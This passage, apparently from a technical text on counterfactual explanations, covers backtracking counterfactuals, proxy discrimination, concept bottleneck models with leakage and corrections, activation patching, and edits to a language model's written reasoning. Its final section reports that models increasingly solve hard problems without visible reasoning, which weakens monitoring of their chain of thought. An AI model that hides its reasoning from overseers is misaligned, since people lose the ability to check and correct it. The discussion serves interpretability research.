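The required rise in salary is $10,000 for k = 0.3, but about $16,700 for k = 0.1. An applicant who got the $10,000 rise and saved only a tenth of it would reach $215,000, and the lender would reject them again. If the better job were in an expensive city and savings fell by a fifth of the rise, no salary would be high enough. The $25,000 rise calculated with savings fixed doesn't depend on k, and it works for any applicant who can keep savings from falling, so it may be the safer target for someone who doesn't know k.

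### Backtracking counterfactuals

"What if this applicant had $30,000 in savings?" has more than one answer, even when the causal model is known. The usual method sets savings to $30,000 and cuts the link from salary, as if a relative had paid money into the account. The salary stays at $75,000, and the total is $225,000. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps the link, so different background conditions have to account for the $30,000 in savings. u could have been $7,500 instead of $2,500, which leaves the salary and the total the same as in the usual method. Alternatively, u could have stayed the same and the salary could have been $91,667, which gives a total of $241,667. A mixture of the two changes is also possible.

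*Backtracking Counterfactuals* leaves the measure of closeness to the analyst, and the choice has a large effect on the answer. Suppose we look for the closest background conditions that lead to approval, by minimising the sum of the squared changes in salary and u. If a dollar counts equally in both, most of the change goes to u. But in the applicants that Karimi and colleagues simulated, salaries vary far more than u does. Scaling each change by its usual variation shifts nearly all of it to salary. All the cases below only just reach $225,000:

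| Method | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Raise salary, hold savings fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Raise savings, hold salary fixed | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Raise salary, let savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 |
| Backtrack, counting dollars equally | $77,000 | $29,600 |
| Backtrack, scaling by usual variation | about $84,760 | about $28,050 |

Backtracking suits questions about how a different result could have come about. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* cites experiments in which most people did not backtrack when asked about the effects of an imagined event, but were more likely to when asked about its causes. An applicant planning to ask for a rise is interested in effects, and according to the paper, advice on what to do should treat the change as an intervention. The paper also proves that backtracking answers depend only on which observed values each set of background conditions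 produces. Two models that match in this respect give the same answers, even if salary determines savings in one and savings determine salary in the other. So backtracking needs less causal knowledge, but it can't show which variable to change.

Researchers have since turned the idea into practical search methods. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) looks for the closest background conditions that give the desired prediction. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* points out that the resulting input can be far from the original, so its own method, BRACE, minimises

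(distance between inputs) + λ × (distance between background conditions).

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary search for the nearest input that changes the prediction. A larger λ gives more weight to the causal model. BRACE avoids searching every possible set of interventions, which double in number with each additional feature. But it assumes all the causal equations are known, so it doesn't solve the problem that Karimi and colleagues acknowledged in 2020.

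Other recent methods use only the correlations in the data. Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, write that most counterfactual methods still treat features as independent, and may recommend more education without a higher age. They search for counterfactuals for a Bayesian network classifier with continuous features, using a distance that accounts for correlation. With this type of distance, if two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, raising both by 1 is a move of about 1.0, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 is a move of about 4.5.

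Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, look for a path to the desired prediction that avoids regions where cases are rare. On 15 synthetic datasets, their method produced simpler and more actionable explanations than FACE, an older method that moves from one training case to another. Actionability here means a short path through common cases, which is also what their search is designed to find.

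Both methods reduce the chance of comparing the applicant with someone who couldn't exist. Neither predicts how a higher salary would affect savings, and Liao and colleagues say that the graph in their classifier doesn't represent interventions.

### Sensitive attributes and proxies

The same assumption can hide discrimination. To test a lender's classifier, an auditor might change the recorded gender of each applicant and keep every other input fixed. In Karimi and colleagues' credit graph, gender affects the amount of credit and, through it, the repayment period. Changing only the gender field leaves both at their old values, so the test compares a man with a woman who has the same loan and misses any effect that gender has through the loan.

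If the developers removed gender from the inputs, the response is zero by construction. The classifier may still use a *proxy*, an input that carries information about the missing attribute. Suppose a lender's classifier gives applicants a probability of approval of 0.73, or 0.27 if they have had a career break, and 40% of women and 10% of men have had one. The average probability is then

- for women: 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.55
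- for men: 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.68

Changing the recorded gender would not reveal this gap. Likewise, even if changing race or sex in the parole case had left the classifier's probabilities the same, the classifier could still have treated the groups differently.

Conditioning does reveal the gap, because it lets the other inputs vary with gender. If x₂ in the earlier example were a sensitive attribute missing from the model, the shift to 1.8 would be a useful warning, whereas Janzing and colleagues consider it a false attribution. Chen and colleagues tested a model that predicts five-year mortality from a health survey of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditioning because it correlates with inputs the model did use, such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues suggest using the same method to detect reliance on an excluded sensitive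 feature, and note that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

A gap of this kind doesn't prove unfair treatment, because it would be the same size whether career breaks predict default or the lender has no good reason to use them. The auditor can set the career break itself to "no" and measure the response, which is 0.46 for everyone who has had one. This identifies the input responsible for the gap, and the auditor can then ask the lender to justify using that input with repayment records.

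It is harder to say what would have happened to a particular woman if she had been a man. The auditor would have to decide whether she would still have had a career break, and perhaps whether she would have asked for a different loan. As with salary and savings, the auditor can't learn this from the classifier, and the result depends on the causal model they choose.

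## Fixing intermediate outputs in neural networks

Salary can be an input to a loan classifier, so an analyst can ask how the classifier responds when it changes. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and few people want to know how it responds to a change in a single pixel. A radiologist would rather know whether a network would still grade a knee as severely arthritic if it hadn't detected a bone spur, but an ordinary neural network has no "bone spur" variable to change.

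A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network in two parts. An encoder predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space", and a head predicts the final class from those concepts alone. Such models already existed for a few tasks, including face recognition, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave a simple way to turn any image network into one and studied what happens when someone changes a concept.

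The concepts are upstream class variables, so the model is a kind of classifier chain. Its head never receives the image, so the direct response to any change in the image is zero. The concepts can also be answers to questions. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the structure is the same when a language model answers fixed questions about a case and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

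### Correcting a concept

Suppose a simplified knee model has only two concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1, and computes the log-odds of severe arthritis as

−3 + 3 × (bone spur) + 3 × (narrow joint space).

For one X-ray, the encoder gives both concepts a score of 0.2. The log-odds are −1.8 and the probability of severe arthritis is 0.14. A radiologist sees a bone spur in the image, so she sets the bone spur score to 1, leaves the other at 0.2 and reruns the head. The log-odds rise to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65.

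As with overwriting the rain prediction, the result shows how the head uses "bone spur", but not what in the image would have raised the score. A correction can improve the prediction even if the concept does not cause the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be good evidence of arthritis without causing it.

### The knee X-rays and the birds

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, the model grades the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use. In the other, it identifies 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the models in three ways:

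- independent: the head learns from the true concepts
- sequential: the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from its predictions
- joint: both parts learn together, minimising the error on the final class plus λ times the error on the concepts

Independent and sequential training correspond to training the later classifiers of a chain on true or on predicted upstream classes. Joint training adds the possibility that the encoder will adjust its concepts to suit the head. Before any corrections, the errors were:

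| Model | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network trained without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert who replaces predicted concepts with true ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any corrections, but did best when all ten concepts were corrected. Its head had been trained on true concepts, which it was now receiving. A linear head gained less from corrections than a small neural network, although the two had been about equally accurate beforehand, and Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

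Corrections also helped on the birds, but it took several to make a large difference. The simulated expert chose concepts at random, and the encoder got only about 3% of them wrong, so most corrections matched its predictions. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found that the benefit varies a lot with the rule for choosing which concepts to correct.

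The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, and assumed an expert who never makes mistakes. Correcting many attributes can therefore come close to giving the model the species. The independent model also starts 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the network without concepts, so the first corrections only close that gap. For this reason, Skirzyński and colleagues measure the benefit as accuracy after corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary network. Of 123 papers on concept models since 2020, they count 72 that use this bird dataset, so much of what researchers know about correcting concepts comes from it. They list noisy, missing and subjective labels among its faults.

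### Information hidden in soft scores

One of the knee models got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concept scores. They had trained it jointly with a very low λ, which gave accurate grades much more weight than accurate concepts, so its scores did not match the concepts closely.

A concept's score between 0 and 1 can carry information that the concept's true yes-or-no value does not contain, which researchers call *information leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows this on an artificial task with two concepts, where the final class is "yes" if either concept is present. In a model with hard passing, the scores for the first concept were mostly close to 0 or 1, like the true values. In a jointly trained model with soft passing and a low λ, the scores for the first concept followed the final class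 more closely than they followed the concept.

Some invented scores for the same task show how an accurate correction can cause a wrong prediction. Suppose the encoder gives the first concept a score of 0.95 when it is present, 0.45 when only the second concept is present, and 0.05 when neither is. Counting scores above 0.5 as "present" gets the first concept right every time. A head that outputs "yes" whenever this score is above 0.25 also gets the final class right every time, without using the second concept's score. When only the second concept is present, a user correctly marks the first as absent by replacing 0.45 with 0. The head then wrongly switches to "no", because the 0.45 was its only evidence that the second concept was present.

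Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much information leaks. They withheld some relevant properties from the concept list and tested how far the concept layer still reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the true concepts explain. Their remedy is a penalty during training that pushes each score towards a value that depends only on its own concept. The table gives results for identifying the shape of an object (the MPI3D images) and for sorting photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10):

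| Model | Leakage, shapes | Accuracy, shapes | Leakage, photographs | Accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Light penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Heavy penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On the shapes, the ordinary model is almost perfect, but its accuracy falls to about 25% once the leakage is gone. Nearly all its accuracy came from information that its named concepts don't contain. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts.

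A simpler test is to retrain the model on scrambled concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives each training image the concept labels of another image, so the labels carry no information about the image or its class. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on the ten-class photographs. In the paper's tests, its own model shows no sign of leakage, while an earlier model with continuous concept scores leaks strongly.

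Leakage seems to affect how models respond to corrections. On the ten-class photographs and the birds, Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could raise the error of ordinary concept bottleneck models, while models with a light or medium penalty improved the most. On a set of animal photographs, all the models leaked little and responded in nearly the same way. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which tests a similar penalty, also finds that the accuracy of jointly trained soft models dips partway through a series of corrections but rises steadily when the penalty is added. Hard models start with much lower accuracy and improve slowly over the first few corrections, but eventually reach high accuracy.

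But this explanation is incomplete. On the ten-class photographs, the penalty made corrections more effective even though it hardly changed the measured leakage. Some of the benefit may come from the values inserted. Many ordinary models pass unbounded scores to the head, so a certain "yes" would be infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore inserted the 95th percentile of each concept's scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no", which are arbitrary choices. The penalty gives each concept a standard value for "yes" and "no" during training, so a correction inserts a number like those the head received in training. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities to the head instead of scores, corrections also worked better, although the share of birds misidentified rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

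### Correlated concepts

When the radiologist corrected "bone spur", the score for "narrow joint space" stayed at 0.2. But suppose the two usually occur together, and X-rays like this one have a 0.18 probability of showing both, 0.78 of showing neither and 0.02 of showing each alone. Each concept then has a probability of 0.2, as before. Once the radiologist has confirmed a bone spur, the probability of a narrow joint space is 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. Setting the "narrow joint space" score to 0.9 as well raises the log-odds of severe arthritis to 2.7 and its probability to 0.94, compared with 0.65 when only the "bone spur" score changes.

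Setting a class is different from conditioning on it. The radiologist has made an observation, so the score for "narrow joint space" should change too, but an ordinary concept bottleneck model can't update it in response.

Koh and colleagues avoided the worst cases in the bird dataset by correcting related attributes as a group. If the expert says the wing is red, "red wing" becomes 1 and "black wing" becomes 0 in the same step. Otherwise the head could receive values describing a wing that is both entirely red and entirely black, a combination absent from its training data. Grouping works for attributes that exclude one another, but it doesn't help with looser associations, such as between bone spurs and a narrow joint space.

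Some newer designs model these associations. An autoregressive concept bottleneck model predicts each concept partly from the earlier ones, like a classifier chain, and a stochastic one models the probabilities of all the concepts jointly, so that correcting one can update the others. Almudévar and colleagues found that both types gained more reliably from corrections than ordinary models. They attribute this to reduced leakage, because both designs also restrict the information that reaches the head. Their own models, which leave the other concepts at their old values, did better still with a light or medium penalty. Stale values for correlated concepts therefore seem to have been a smaller problem than leakage in these tests, but the models differ in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot measure how much harm stale values do.

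### Side paths around the concepts

A list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters for a task. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models on the birds with only 22 concepts. An independently trained concept bottleneck model was right 47.6% of the time, while a *hybrid* model, which also passes 500 unnamed values from the image to the head, was right 73.3% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that nobody would choose the less accurate model, and that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

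The unnamed values form a side path that makes corrections harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side path might carry the same concept the user is trying to change. The head would then receive "bone spur" from the radiologist and "no bone spur" from the side path. If it relies on the side path, the correction has little effect. Espinosa Zarlenga found this in several models trained with few concepts, including large hybrid ones, whose accuracy hardly improved with more corrections.

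The remedy is to include corrections in training. Espinosa Zarlenga penalises the errors the model makes when every concept has its true value, in addition to the usual errors. With a strong penalty, all the previously unresponsive models improved when given corrections, and they lost no accuracy on the birds or the concepts. The hybrid model also came to use the concepts much as the strict model does. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted values were also among the strict model's top five, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared an average of 4.5.

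This training can even make a network respond to concepts that it was never trained to predict. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, assigned 22 of its internal values to the 22 concepts, and trained it only to name the species, both normally and with the true concepts inserted in place of those values. Corrections then improved the network's predictions. The 22 values also came to track the concepts, though less accurately than in a concept bottleneck model. A good response to corrections therefore shows that the head can use a true concept when it receives one, but not that the encoder had supplied an accurate one.

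Corrections can still do harm when only some of the concepts have been corrected. Suppose the side path carries a signal that the encoder has got "bone spur" wrong, and the head reverses the concept whenever the signal is on. If the encoder misses a spur, the head reverses the mistake and gets the class right. When the radiologist corrects the concept, the signal stays on, so the head reverses the true value and gets the class wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that a true correction can do arbitrarily large harm, even in models that nearly satisfy Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage: the model keeps the relevant information the concepts lack, and each concept's own information stays in the part a correction changes. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that such conditions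 cannot guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the head.

To see how common this is, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Models that weren't trained on corrections had a higher average loss after all 50 corrections than before the first. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty fixed that, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was still higher at some point than with no corrections. A user who checks only three of the 50 concepts could stop at such a point.

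Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. It cut the share of correction orders with a harmful point from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Any increase counts as harmful, however small, and most of those that remained after the second penalty must have been tiny. These figures are averages over many images, so they don't show how often a correction spoils the prediction for a particular bird. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what distinguishes the species. Verghese and colleagues suggest that stale values for correlated concepts can also cause harm, but they did not test this separately.

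### When the output does not change

A null response means only that the output stayed the same for this input, with this value inserted and everything else held fixed. The model may not use the concept, but the output could also have stayed the same for several other reasons.

When correcting a concept barely affects the classifier's output, the simplest explanation is that the correction barely changed the concept's value. If the encoder already gives "bone spur" a score of 0.98, replacing it with 1 cannot have much effect. An analyst who wants to know whether the head uses the concept should also insert the opposite value, even though it is false, because a model with a very accurate encoder may gain nothing from true concepts and still respond strongly to false ones.

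Changing one concept may not change the output, because another concept may be enough to keep it the same. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test in which a model checks whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and the grid is valid only if all 27 are satisfied. If the encoder wrongly marks two of them as violated, correcting only one leaves the answer at "invalid". With an independent error rate of 1% per concept, the model would reject about 24% of valid grids. About 3% of valid grids would have two or more errors, so no single correction would change the answer. The same redundancy hides the influence of low pressure on a hot day, and in both cases the remedy is to change several concepts together.

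Correcting a concept may not change the output if information about the concept also reaches the output through a side path, as in the unresponsive hybrid models, or if the output doesn't depend on the concept at all. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts both the concepts and the final class directly from the image. It named birds more accurately than any of their concept bottleneck models, with an error of 16.2%, and it displays its concepts in the same way. Overwriting a concept can never change the class, because the network doesn't compute the class from the concepts. Users could easily mistake the displayed concepts for the reasons behind the prediction.

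### Unnamed internal activations

Most networks, including large language models, have no layer of named concepts. An analyst can still change the numbers inside them, called *activations*, by copying values from another input, a technique known as *activation patching*. For example, a language model may continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The analyst

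- runs the model on the Colosseum sentence and saves the activations at one layer and one word;
- runs it on the Eiffel Tower sentence, but inserts the saved activations at the same place;
- recomputes all the later layers and compares the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the normal run.

If "Rome" becomes much more likely, those activations carry information that the later layers use to predict the city. Copying has an advantage over correcting a concept because the network really produces the inserted value, so nobody has to decide what number stands for a definite "yes". However, the copied value may still form an unusual combination with the unchanged activations.

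The disadvantage is that the copied activations have no label. They may encode the city, the country, the age of the building or all three, and the response reflects the combined effect of everything they encode. Finding a pattern that predicts a concept doesn't fully solve this. Koh and colleagues could predict the bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations with an error of about 9%, compared with 3% in a concept bottleneck model, but they point out that this doesn't show how to change one attribute alone. Researchers also use *sparse autoencoders* to break a language model's activations down into features that each respond to a single concept. Espinosa Zarlenga compares changing such a feature to correcting a concept in a model with side paths, because the rest of the activations still carry other information.

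If patching an activation doesn't change the probabilities, that is again weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information in it. The same information may also reach the output through another layer or word, and the unpatched activations still favour "Paris".

### Written reasoning steps

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an analyst can treat each step as an intermediate output. Suppose a model calculates the cost of six tickets at £17 each plus a £5 fee. It writes "6 × 17 = 102", then "102 + 5 = 107", and answers £107. The analyst changes the first step to "6 × 17 = 112", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. An answer of £117 shows that the model used the altered step.

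The analyst must choose whether to delete or keep the later steps, just as with the later classes in a long classifier chain. Deleting them lets the change spread through the rest of the reasoning. Keeping "102 + 5 = 107" and regenerating only the final answer tests whether the answer depends directly on the first step, which it probably doesn't here. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the analyst should generate many answers with and without the change and compare how often each answer occurs.

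If the model still answers £107, it may have detected the mistake and corrected it, which means that it did process the step. It may also have recalculated the sum from the question, which is still in its input, and it may not need to write anything down to do so. The question can therefore lead to the answer without the step, and nobody can remove the question without changing the task.

That last possibility has become much more serious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The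 limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks and estimates that the length of task the model can do without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The ticket sum is far below that level, so such a model could ignore every written step and still answer £107. An analyst can check for this by asking the same question without allowing written reasoning. If the model still gets it right, an unchanged answer after an edit is very weak evidence about whether the written steps normally contribute. Edits are more informative on problems that the model can solve only by writing the steps down, and such problems become fewer with each new generation of models.
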